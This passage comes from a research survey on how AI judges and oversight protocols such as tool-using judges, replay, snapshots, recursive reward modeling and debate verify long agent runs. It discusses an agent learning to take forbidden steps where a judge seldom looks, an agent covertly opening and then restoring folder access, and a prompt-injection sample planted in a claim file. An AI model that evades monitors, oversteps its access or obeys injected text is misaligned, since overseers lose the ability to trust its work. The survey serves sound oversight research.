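| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 53% → 29% | 14% → 33% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 39% → 35% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 43% → 68% | 37% → 38% |

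Tools helped four of the eight models and hurt the other four. They lowered both of GPT-5.5's error rates and gave it the best score of any judge. Qwen 3.6 27B rejected four times as many good runs when it had to find the evidence itself. Gemma 4 31B, which made an average of only 2.3 tool calls and opened one image per recording, scored below chance.

Other conditions changed along with the tools. The direct judges received every screenshot shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, and for some models, including Qwen, the researchers merged four screenshots into one image. The judges with tools could open the saved screenshots individually. Scores also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Qwen scored 71.6% in one harness, 70.4% in another and 51.2% in a third.

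The way the harder set was selected may also have hurt Qwen's score. The set was defined by three open models working with tools, one of them an earlier Qwen, so it overrepresents recordings that such judges get wrong. This can't fully explain the result, because Qwen also did better without tools on the easier set (96.0% versus 93.6%).

GPT-5.5 used about 19 tool calls, 12 images and 514,000 input tokens per recording and cost $0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 made half as many calls but cost $0.66. Even GPT-5.5, the best judge, had trouble with bad side effects, the type of failure in the expense run. It rejected the recording and named the correct type of failure for 78% of critical mistakes but only 24% of bad side effects. No other judge with tools exceeded 12% on side effects. These figures understate how many bad runs the judges rejected, because a rejection with the wrong label counts as a miss.

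Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which mattered. Balanced accuracy was 49.1% with only the instruction and the final screenshot, which is no better than guessing. It was 57.7% with the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots. A judge of these recordings therefore needs evidence from before the final screenshot. However, the benchmark's failures are near misses by people, so it doesn't cover crashes, loops or other typical agent failures.

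### Judges that operate the software

You et al. find that most judges with tools run code or search, and that fewer operate a computer's interface. In October 2026, two separate teams published judges that do, and both named theirs VeriCUA.

In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge explores the machine before it writes its list of requirements, because the instruction may leave out details it needs, such as where an application stores saved notes. The judge then checks each requirement by looking at the screen or by reading files and databases with code. It separates observations of the machine from the agent's own claims. A claim can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement was met, so the judge would have to read the PDF before accepting the expense agent's message that finance has the correct totals. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement,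 but rejecting one takes two separate checks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

The table compares this judge with a direct judge on phone tasks, desktop tasks and tasks in scientific software. Both judges used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | False positive rate, direct → VeriCUA | False negative rate, direct → VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
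| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% → 7.7% | 30.3% → 12.1% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% → 13.9% | 25.0% → 28.7% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (science) | 24.8% → 5.4% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

The error rates count an abstention as a rejection, so abstaining automatically lowers the false positive rate. Abstentions alone can't explain the improvement, though, because VeriCUA passed as many successful runs as the direct judge on ScienceBoard and more on AndroidWorld. On AndroidWorld, reading stored data let the judge decide more runs than screen inspection alone, with no increase in false positives.

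Reading the folder's settings once, like any check of the final state, would miss access that the agent granted and then removed. The judge would catch the exposure only if its list included a requirement that access stay restricted throughout the run and the judge checked the record for violations.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge starts with a list of the agent's actions and the agent's most recent screenshots. It writes a set of checks and marks each satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the Probe, then operates the software to look for evidence on the unresolved checks and reports back. The judge can request this at most twice.

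The judge's choice of checks can determine whether it reaches a verdict. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed speaker notes. GPT-5.4 asked the Probe for a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without settling the question. The trained judge asked the Probe to find a slide with missing notes, and one such slide was enough to fail the run. In another task, the trained judge named the settings menu that contained the answer, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. Without that hint, the Probe took nine steps and never found it.

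With prompting alone, GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmarks' own checks on 68.1% of runs, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.6%, and training raised it to 74.1%. *Agentic Reward Modeling*, a February 2026 paper by Cui, Huang and colleagues, describes a system that also has the judge interact with the environment. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' tests, that system reached 64.0% with the same small model. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 81.9% and the trained judge 82.0%, so the trained judge's overall lead came from the phone and web tasks. Without the Probe's access to the environment, the trained judge reached only 74.1% on desktop tasks.

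Wang, Lu and colleagues also used their judge's verdicts to train a desktop agent. The agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 43.9% before training and 45.7% when trained on rewards from the untrained judge. These differences of nine and four tasks are weak evidence that better verdicts produced a better agent.

A judge could go further and create the situation it needs to observe. You et al. suggest that future judges could generate their own tests, counterexamples and environment states when the available evidence is insufficient. To test the expense run, a judge could sign in with an account from another department and try to open a claim. It could also change one amount in a copy of the workbook to check that the total updates, and so comes from a working formula rather than a typed number. Such tests can reveal faults that no existing file shows,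 but the judge has to choose tests that a good run would pass and a bad one would fail.

### The judge's own selection

Selection is still a problem when the judge can search the record, because the judge chooses what to open. GPT-5.5 opened 12 images per recording, about a tenth of the screenshots in a typical one.

The same-view limit also applies to a judge that can search the record and test the environment. Let d be the probability that the judge opens something that differs between the run that exposed the claims and its twin, in which the agent asked the folder's owner for access. The differing item could be a screenshot, a log entry or the current settings. Until the judge opens such an item, it has the same information in both runs, so it chooses its next action with the same probabilities. If it never opens one, it is equally likely to flag either run. Its flag rates on the two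 runs can therefore differ by at most d, so its balanced accuracy on the pair can't exceed (1 + d)/2.

With d = 0, this gives the 50% limit for a fixed view of the last 20 steps. If an agentic judge finds the relevant evidence in 60% of its attempts, d = 0.6 and the limit is 80%, however well it reasons about what it finds. A complete list of actions, readable labels and a mandatory check for every requirement raise d. An agent in training could lower d by learning to take forbidden steps where the judge seldom looks.

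The AgentHorizon results suggest that some models judge better when someone else chooses what they see. The survey by You and colleagues offers further evidence that agentic judging doesn't guarantee better verdicts. It compared five agentic judges with three reasoning models that used no tools, on benchmarks that ask which of two written answers is better. On one of these, JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7%, while the best model without tools scored 67.7%. The other four agentic judges scored between 45% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The systems used different underlying models, and most of the relevant evidence was already in the answers, so the comparison shows little about whether tools help when evidence is missing. It does suggest that tools are not worth adding when the judge already has the evidence it needs.

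### When a check changes the evidence

Testing an environment can alter it. Opening the expense workbook in a spreadsheet program may recalculate its formulas, so the judge would see a correct total even if the saved file had contained an old one. Exporting the PDF again to see whether the totals match could overwrite the original. Wang, Lu and colleagues allow only one judgment per finished run during training, partly because the Probe's actions change the environment. They instruct the Probe to inspect the software without completing or repairing the agent's work, but this does little to prevent accidental clicks.

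Sun, Yu and colleagues use stricter controls. Their judge can use only an approved list of reading operations, and the software compares the stored data before and after each plan to detect changes. On AndroidWorld, they also save a snapshot of the phone when the run ends, so that every judgment starts from the same state. These controls rule out some useful tests, such as signing in as another employee or changing an amount, because those tests do more than read data.

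The contents of the record and the environment can also mislead the judge. A claim file could contain "Reviewer: the owner has approved company-wide access", and the judge might treat it as a fact or an instruction. You et al. list such prompt injection among the risks of giving judges tools, along with tool misuse and unintended side effects. They recommend limited permissions, explicit stopping rules, and referral to a person when the judge can't settle a case safely. In the expense run, even a judge that only reads needs permission to open claims that the user wanted to keep within finance.

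## What it costs to read or replay a whole run

On AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 of the 121 screenshots in a typical recording. Whether that is a sensible saving depends on what a fuller check would cost, and a fuller check can mean four things:

- **Reading once.** The judge receives the whole record in one request and returns a verdict.
- **Reading many times.** One or more judges go through the same record again for each step, criterion or vote.
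- **Replaying.** Software executes the recorded actions again to restore the state that the agent left. This takes machine time but no tokens.
- **Redoing.** An agent or a person does the task again from the beginning and chooses new actions.

### One reading against the agent's 200

Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, which makes 400,000 tokens in total. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the agent's software sends it the whole history at every step. Over the run, the agent takes in

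2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × (200 × 201)/2 = 40.2 million tokens

A judge that reads the finished record once takes in 0.4 million, about a hundredth as much.

Caching reduces the difference. Providers can store text that a model has already processed and charge less when the next request repeats it. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests how well agents find causes in time-series data, lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and at about a fifth for MiniMax M2.7. At a tenth, the agent's 0.4 million new tokens and 39.8 million repeated ones cost as much as 4.4 million full-price tokens. The judge's input is all new and gets no discount, so its reading costs about 9% as much as the agent's.

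For a run of T steps of equal size, with cached input at a fraction c of the full price, the ratio is

judge/agent = 1/(1 + c(T − 1)/2)

With c = 0.1, the ratio is 17% for the 100-step expense run. It also rises if the agent compacts its context. If the 200-step agent restarted from a short summary every 50 steps, it would take in only about 10 million tokens, and one reading by the judge would cost about 29% as much as that input. Counting output lowers the ratio, because the agent writes something at every step and the three most expensive models in the *TraceBench* list charge five or six times as much for output as for input.

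Judges that read the record repeatedly can lose this advantage. The table assumes the same 200-step run and ten criteria.

| Reader | Input tokens | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, rereading its history at each step | 40.2 million | 4.4 million |
| Judge, one reading | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Judge, five votes | 2 million | 0.6 million |
| Judge, one request per criterion | 4 million | 0.8 million |
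| Judge, one request per step | 80 million | 8.4 million |
| Judge, one request per step and criterion | 800 million | 80 million |

Judging a run costs more than producing it once the judge has read it about 100 times, or 11 times if the judge's requests can't share a cache, as when each vote comes from a different model. Caches also expire. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7, which charge 25% extra to store input for five minutes and double to store it for an hour.

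A judge that searches the record with tools also rereads its own history after each tool call. In AgentHorizon, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 1.4 million input tokens per recording to look at 30 images. GPT-5.5's 514,000 input tokens per recording would cost $2.57 without caching at the prices in *TraceBench*. Lù and colleagues report $0.40, so most of that input must have been cached.

### From 500 requests per run to one

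OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark with human labels on every step, needed a judge that could answer the same questions as its annotators. Wang and colleagues tried three main designs.

They first sent a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, asking whether the step targeted that subgoal. If it did, further requests covered feasibility, progress and completion. An average run has 55 steps and 9.2 subgoals, so the first question alone takes about 500 requests per run, or roughly 155,000 for the benchmark. The software could send all of these at the same time because each contained a single step. But the judge had no information about earlier steps, and it had to process each screenshot about nine times.

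The second design used the order of the subgoals. An agent in OSWorld-Pro normally continues with its current subgoal or moves to the next, so the researchers told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted and asked about all the subgoals together. This cut the number of requests to one per step, but each request had to wait for the previous answer.

Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier requests. Their final design puts every screenshot, action and piece of the agent's reasoning into one request, and the judge labels all the steps together.

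Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted these requests. Many models can handle the average input of 144,566 tokens per task, or about 2,600 per step. At that rate, though, the longest run, with 149 steps, would need about 390,000 tokens, and some providers also limit the number or file size of images. Other models might have worked with smaller images. Lù and colleagues fitted up to 300 screenshots into a request by shrinking each to about a twelfth as many pixels as an OSWorld-Pro screenshot. But shrinking can make small text, such as the label on a sharing menu, unreadable.

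The table shows what it cost to judge all 305 tasks once, without caching.

| Judge | No reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $9.53 | $15.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $95.36 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $188.99 | $249.60 |

All the judges read the same input. Based on the totals, Sol's input price appears to be about $4 per million tokens, so reading accounts for about $176 of its highest total cost. Turning off reasoning therefore saves only a quarter of the cost, while switching from Sol to Luna saves 94%. At maximum reasoning, Luna correctly judged the final status of 91.2% of subgoals, compared with 94.1% for Sol, but it was much worse at recognising progress.

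At its highest setting, Sol cost about $0.82 per run as a judge, and how much that adds to the total cost depends on the agent. Sol cost $9.56 per task as an agent, even with caching, so judging added about 9%. This is close to the figure for the 200-step example, but partly by coincidence. Sol's runs averaged 53 steps, for which the formula gives 28%, so the agent must have had substantial costs that the formula leaves out. Luna cost $0.51 per task as an agent, and Qwen 3.8 27B cost $0.15. The same judge would cost more than either of them, and about five times as much as Qwen.

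Wang and colleagues ran each judge only once to save money, since its average score had differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs in early experiments.

### Hours of human reading

People took far longer, with OSWorld-Pro's annotators needing 5 to 20 hours per task. The labels took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes for each of the roughly 16,800 steps. At first, reviewers only commented on the annotators' finished work, but they struggled to give thorough feedback on such long runs. Wang and colleagues then had each reviewer label the run independently before seeing the annotator's answers, so two people had to work through each run in full.

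At $15 an hour, the wage Zhuge and colleagues assumed for their experts, 5,000 hours would cost $75,000, or 300 times what the most expensive model cost for the same tasks. But Wang and colleagues could measure the judge's accuracy only because people had already labelled the runs. A developer who wants to use a model judge on a new kind of task still has to pay for some human labels.

Reviewers need much less time to answer a narrower question. AgentHorizon's reviewers checked its 850 negative items, each a recording paired with the wrong instruction, in 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per item. The recordings average about 12 minutes, so reviewers had time to watch each one about once. Other rounds of review took 2.9 hours per recording. The difference is probably partly because reviewers can confirm a failure by finding one violated requirement, but must check every requirement to confirm a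 success.

### How much of a budget goes to judging

Few projects report the cost of judging separately, and the reported figures vary widely. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about coding agents that do harm while succeeding at a task, cost $1,224 to build. Running the agents accounted for 70% of that, a model that proposed test cases for 26%, and judging for 3.9%.

Judging's share of the budget was ten times higher in *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), which tested 16 models on 100 web-research tasks. Judging took $1,131 of an estimated $2,943, or 38%, and 318 of 1,355 hours of running time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked each part of an agent's answer against the web pages the answer cited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max then each examined the agent's search rounds one at a time, and Qwen3.7-Max settled their disagreements.

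These judges read only about a tenth as many tokens as the agents, 259 million against 2.8 billion. But they wrote 163 million tokens, while the agents wrote an estimated 60 million. This output accounts for more than half of the cost of judging, so an estimate based only on reading would be too low by more than half.

The 38% is probably too low for a developer who uses caching. Liu and colleagues priced all the agents' input at the full rate, but about 96% of it was repeated history, by the same arithmetic as before. If repeated input were billed at a tenth of the full rate, the agents' bill would fall from $1,812 to roughly $400. The judges' bill would fall much less, because so much of it is for output, and judging would become the larger expense.

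Judging can also slow down training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to grade every search round in an agent's successful runs. Training took 11.7 hours on five graphics processors, one reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four without it. The total rose from 35.2 to 58.5 processor-hours, so judging took up about 40% of the computing. With the judge, the agent's accuracy on a set of difficult questions rose from 29.9% to 31.4%. These runs had at most ten rounds, and longer ones would need more grading.

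Limiting the length of the record makes the cost of judging predictable. LiteTrajEval, the system from Phan and colleagues that fits any log into 50,000 characters, judged 73 failed runs for $0.42 in 31 minutes. AgentRx, which makes several requests per run, took $2.46 and almost four and a half hours with the same model. On the longer set of logs, AgentRx read an average of 54,000 tokens per run, probably two to three times the length of the log. It took up to 15 minutes to judge a run, while LiteTrajEval never took more than 63 seconds. Phan and colleagues use LiteTrajEval on an agent that diagnoses cloud failures in hundreds of runs a day, and say they can afford to judge every run and to judge them all again after each change to the agent.

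### Executing the actions again

The expense record doesn't show a judge the total in the exported PDF. To check it, the judge needs the environment as the agent left it, which replay can rebuild if the software has already reset the machine for the next task.

Let e_t be the full state of the environment after step t, of which the screenshot s_t shows only a part. Replay starts from a fresh copy of e_0 and executes the recorded actions in order:

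e′_t = E(e′_(t−1), a_t)

E is the environment's response to an action, and primes mark the replayed states. The replay succeeds if e′_T matches e_T in everything the judge will check. At three seconds per action, replaying 200 actions takes ten minutes.

Shi and colleagues used this method to prepare the environments for AJ-Bench, their test of judges with tools. They replayed file and database tasks on local machines. Each run of an office task got its own rented cloud computer, so many judges could work at the same time without changing one another's evidence. The judge began work once the replay reached the final recorded state.

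Replay was reliable partly because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that suited it. They removed office tasks with unstable screens, such as those where a feedback window might pop up, and kept only tasks that ended in the same state each time they executed the actions. A recorded click is often only a pair of coordinates, so if an unexpected window covers the button, the click lands on something else and the remaining actions may go wrong too. Small risks add up over a long run. If each action has a 99% chance of having the same effect as before, all 200 actions in a run succeed only 13% of the time, compared with 82% if each has a 99.9% chance.

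Some runs are unsuitable for replay however carefully the software executes them.

- **The environment has changed.** A website may have a new layout, or a shop may have sold out of the product. Shi and colleagues left out most shopping and travel tasks for this reason, and their judges searched the live web for research tasks instead of using a replay. Even reopening a page can fail. In a sample of 946 answer groups, Liu and colleagues' judge marked 52 (5.5%) as unverifiable, meaning that it could not reach the cited pages.
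- **The outcome is random.** If an installation succeeds half the time, a replay may succeed where the original failed.
- **The actions have effects elsewhere.** Replaying the expense run on the real accounts would email finance a second time and open the claims folder to the whole company again. The good version of the run, in which the agent asked the folder's owner for access, would need the owner to agree again.
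- **Time has passed.** The agent's login may have expired, or the shared folder may contain claims that arrived after the run.

A simulated mail server and file store can prevent a replay from having outside effects, but only if the agent used them in the original run or the designers can copy the real services closely.

Redoing the task lets the agent respond to what it finds, so old actions don't have to match a new environment. But it costs as much as the original run and produces a different one. If a second agent calculates the same total as the PDF, that is evidence that the total is right, but it doesn't show whether the first agent exposed the claims.

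Grading each step by rerunning parts of a run takes far more computation. One method mentioned earlier continues from each step eight times and counts the successes. For the 200-step run, if every continuation also ends at step 200, the agent would read about 43 billion tokens, more than 1,000 times as many as in the original run. The software would also have to restore the environment almost 1,600 times, by replay or from a saved copy.

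### Saving the state instead

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment at one moment. A snapshot taken after step 100 of the expense run would preserve the PDF exactly as the agent exported it, including any random outcome. The judge could open the PDF without rerunning anything, and every judge could start from the same copy.

A final snapshot can't reveal sharing settings that the agent changed and then restored. More frequent snapshots are more likely to catch such changes, and they shorten any replay. With one every 25 steps, a judge that wanted to see the machine just before step 47 could load the snapshot from step 25 and replay 21 actions instead of 46. If each action has a 99% chance of having the same effect as in the original run, the chance of reaching the correct state rises from 63% to 81%.

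Snapshots also cover only the systems that the developer can copy. The company's file-sharing service and the finance team's mailboxes are probably on other machines, so the judge needs logs for them, such as a list of sharing changes with times, a record of who opened each file, and a copy of every sent message. Logs take up little space and remain valid after the systems change, but somebody has to decide in advance what to log. Saved web pages have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues note that live pages may change, disappear or become blocked, while their saved excerpts preserve only selected observations.

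Storing the full record costs little. AgentHorizon's 166 hours of high-resolution video take up 11.1 gigabytes, or about 13 megabytes per recording. A developer who can afford to show the judge only the last 20 steps can still keep all 100 steps of a run, so a person or a more expensive judge can check the earlier ones when a verdict looks doubtful.

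## Can a judge as able as the agent make up for missing context?

Developers often build a judge from the same model as the agent. Such a judge is as able as the agent, so one might expect it to check whatever the agent does, however long the run. This argument comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check unaided.

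### The argument and its missing premise

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning what a user wants from the user's feedback and training an agent on the result. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Where the outcome is too complex for the user, AI helpers assist with the evaluation, and these may even be copies of the agent in training. Their proposal suggests this argument:

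1. A judge built from the agent's own model is as able as the agent.
2. Checking a piece of work is no harder than doing it.
3. So the judge can check whatever the agent can do, and will keep up as the model improves.

OpenAI's developers reason similarly about their coding agent, Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that the coder and its automatic reviewer are the same underlying model, so the team expects both to become more intelligent in parallel. They keep measuring whether the reviewer still has an advantage.

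Leike and colleagues support premise 2 with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick when the checker has all of it. Someone who received only the last tenth of the trip could not tell whether it had missed a point, however good they were at checking. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the judge can get the evidence the agent had, or other evidence that is just as good.

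This premise can fail even in one of Leike and colleagues' own examples, where one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly. If the reviewer has only the paper, it can't know about a failed experiment that the first agent left out.

They also mention an exception to premise 2. Checking a yes-or-no answer may be no easier than working it out, unless the answer comes with an explanation. A judge's verdict is a yes-or-no answer, so a person can check "fail, because of step 47" with much less work than "fail" alone.

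### Identical weights, a tenth of the record

Suppose the agent in the expense run and its judge are the same model, and the judge receives only steps 91 to 100. The judge would recognise the change to the sharing settings at step 47 as a violation if it saw it, but it doesn't see that step, so the same-view limit applies to it as to any other judge. If it receives ten randomly chosen steps instead, step 47 is among them 10% of the time, and its balanced accuracy on the failed run and its successful twin can't exceed 55%.

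The agent can also lose evidence through compaction. A model's context and ability both affect what it can check, and two copies of the same model can have very different contexts.

In WebVoyager, by He and colleagues, the web agent and the judge both ran on GPT-4V, but the judge agreed with people less often when it saw fewer screenshots. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar effect with code. When GPT-5 reviewed only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

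Using the same model as agent and judge can also make the judging worse. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites evidence that models can recognise their own writing, and that the better they are at this, the more they favour it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in agentic judges, warns that this self-preference may have affected its results where Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged runs by the same model.

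OpenAI's code reviewer does somewhat worse on code written by OpenAI's own model, Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on changes by people. In a controlled test, it also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code. This could be because the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, because Codex's mistakes are harder to find, or because people give Codex different kinds of work.

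### Reading a random sample

A judge that can't afford the whole record could read steps chosen at random, so that the agent can't predict which ones it will read. This works badly for rare faults. If a 200-step run has one bad step, a judge that reads 10 steps finds it 10/200 = 5% of the time, and needs to read 190 steps for a 95% chance. If b steps are bad, the chance of reading at least one is

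1 − C(200 − b, 10)/C(200, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 bad steps, the chance is 66%.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) work out when a verifier needs only a few checks to trust a result from a much more powerful but untrusted system. They consider results that depend on many answers from an outside source, such as human judgments, and call the computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of those answers are wrong. For robust computations, they construct protocols in which the number of answers the verifier checks depends mainly on 1/ε.

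Likewise, if a run fails only when at least 5% of its steps are bad, 59 random steps will include a bad one at least 95% of the time, whether the run has 1,000 steps or 100,000. This would make it easy to catch an expense agent that rounded up every claim. But one step was enough to expose the claims, and a random sample can easily miss a single step. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol works for all computations, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Redundancy makes judgments more reliable, but it can't make a run robust against a single harmful action.

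In training, a large penalty might compensate for rare checks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a run that passes and 0 for one that stops honestly at the locked file. Opening the folder lets it finish, and the judge catches this 5% of the time. If a caught run earns −P, opening the folder earns 0.95 − 0.05P on average, so P has to be more than 19 to make it worse than stopping. But if the judge also wrongly flags 2% of good runs, a penalty of 20 reduces their average reward from 1 to 0.58. The agent may also learn slowly from the penalty, because if it opens the folder in 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that the judge catches none of them.

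### Dividing the run among helpers

Several helpers could read the whole run between them. In what Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling, the user trains a first agent with direct feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which helps evaluate a third, and so on. For an agent that writes novels, helpers might summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

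The division has to cover everything that matters, because a new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. If helpers checked only the expense run's amounts, PDF and email, nobody would evaluate access to the claims. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could look for gaps in it.

Dividing the run by steps avoids this problem but can hide faults that span several parts. Ten copies of the model, or helpers, could each read the instruction and ten steps, which would let a model with a small context window cover the whole run. But suppose the agent enters the same claim at step 12 and again at step 78. Each entry matches the claim file, so the two helpers that read them both approve. Checking every pair of parts together would take 45 helpers, each reading 20 steps. Together they would read 900 steps, or nine times the run. For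 faults that involve three parts, the figure rises to 36 times. Passing notes from one helper to the next requires less reading, but someone has to know in advance that the notes should list the claims already entered.

Helpers also make mistakes. If each of ten helpers wrongly objects to 5% of good work and their errors are independent, about 40% of good runs will get at least one objection. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one generation of agents to the next. An agent that learned to ignore sharing settings could reward its successor for ignoring them too, and the successor would then help train the next agent.

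### Halving a disagreement

Two parties that disagree about a long piece of work can show a referee where to look. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes how a client with a weak computer can have several servers run a program and be guaranteed the correct answer if at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain the central idea. If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a step before which their states match and after which they differ. The referee finds it like this:

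1. The referee asks both servers for a hash of the program's state at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if any of the data changes.
2. If the hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half.
3. The referee repeats this on the remaining half until one step is left.
4. The referee executes that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

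Each round halves the number of steps, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds and a million take about 20.

The same search could settle a disagreement about the expense run. Judge A says the claims stayed private, and judge B says they didn't. The referee asks both, "Had anyone outside finance been given access by the end of step t?"

| Step t | Judge A | Judge B | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
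| 50 | No | Yes | 1–50 |
| 25 | No | No | 26–50 |
| 37 | No | No | 38–50 |
| 43 | No | No | 44–50 |
| 46 | No | No | 47–50 |
| 48 | No | Yes | 47–48 |
| 47 | No | Yes | 47 |

After seven questions, the referee opens the screenshots from before and after step 47 and finds that judge B is right. The search depends on how the question is worded. If the agent had restored the settings at step 99 and the referee had asked only whether the folder was open at the end, both judges would have said no, and the referee would have had no disagreement to trace.

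Agent runs can break several of the conditions that make this work:

- **Repeatable steps.** The referee settles a dispute between servers by executing a step again. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, specify a deterministic, self-contained machine, which always does the same thing from the same state and depends on nothing outside it. Even AI training doesn't naturally behave this way, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues had to write software that fixes the order, which added about 60% to the cost of running a small language model. A referee can't repeat many agent steps exactly either, for the reasons that make replay unreliable. The referee can still read the screenshots, but then has to trust that they are genuine and complete.
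- **A committed record.** Both parties must fix their account before the questions start, or a dishonest one could change its answers to steer the search. For an agent, separate software would have to save and hash each step as it happened, before any compaction.
- **Faults in one step.** The search for the duplicated claim would lead to step 78, where the screenshot shows a correct entry. The servers' protocol avoids this because a state includes everything in memory. For the expense run, the state at step 78 would have to include a list of the claims already entered. A report that drifts away from the user's request over 200 small edits may have no first wrong step at all.
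- **An honest party that saw the whole run.** If both judges received only the last 20 steps, both would answer no every time. Arun and colleagues point out that if every server is dishonest, the referee still accepts a wrong result.

Without an opponent, the search is much less reliable. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes a single model using binary search to find the decisive error in a failed run. If a model picked the correct half 80% of the time, it would complete seven rounds without a mistake only 21% of the time. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best method in that study found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

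### Checking one step of a debate

Debate extends this idea to work that requires human judgment. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which one wins. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

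Perfect play could require more computing than any real model can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore designed debates that an honest side can win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest version has three stages:

1. Debater A writes out every step of the work.
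2. Debater B points to a step that it says is wrong, or accepts the work.
3. The judge checks only that step.

For work of T steps, the debaters' computing grows roughly in proportion to T, while the number of questions for the human judge stays constant. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can check a computation of m elementary operations by reading log₂(m) + 3 bits. With 1,024 operations, the judge reads ten bits to learn which operation debater B disputes, one bit for debater A's result and two for the inputs. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least about log₂(n) bits, so no method can do much better.

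A step of an agent run is far more complicated than one operation with two inputs. Judging step 47 requires two screenshots and the user's instruction, but these are still a small part of the record. Debate therefore suits the expense run well if B points to the right step.

But B can do this only if it has read the whole run. Debate moves the reading from the judge to the opponent, which helps when the judge is a person and the opponent is a cheap model. The theorem also assumes that A writes an argument that a person with unlimited time could check. If A claims that the PDF has the correct total, someone has to open the PDF to check.

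Chen and colleagues question two further assumptions, that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Making B a copy of A guarantees equal ability but may make it less safe to assume that one is truthful. If the model doesn't treat opening the folder as a problem, its copy may not object. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which uses two competing systems to assess a third, lets them have better access to the truth instead of more computing power, but still requires one of them to be honest.

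### When judgments vary

People don't always answer the same question the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow for this with a number K, which limits how much small errors can affect the final result. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result may change by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K².

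For example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might exclude one and predict that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters check the study. The model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This saves effort only if K is much smaller than √T. A run that passes only if raters approve all 100 of its steps can have a K of about 100, far above √100 = 10. The published protocol also has large constants. Even when K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers, because the judge has to detect a difference of 1/600 in a probability. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem shows how the effort grows with the length of the work, but it doesn't show that the effort is practical. The simpler debate covers questions with clear answers, such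 as who has access to a folder, so they avoid this problem.

### Flaws that nobody can find

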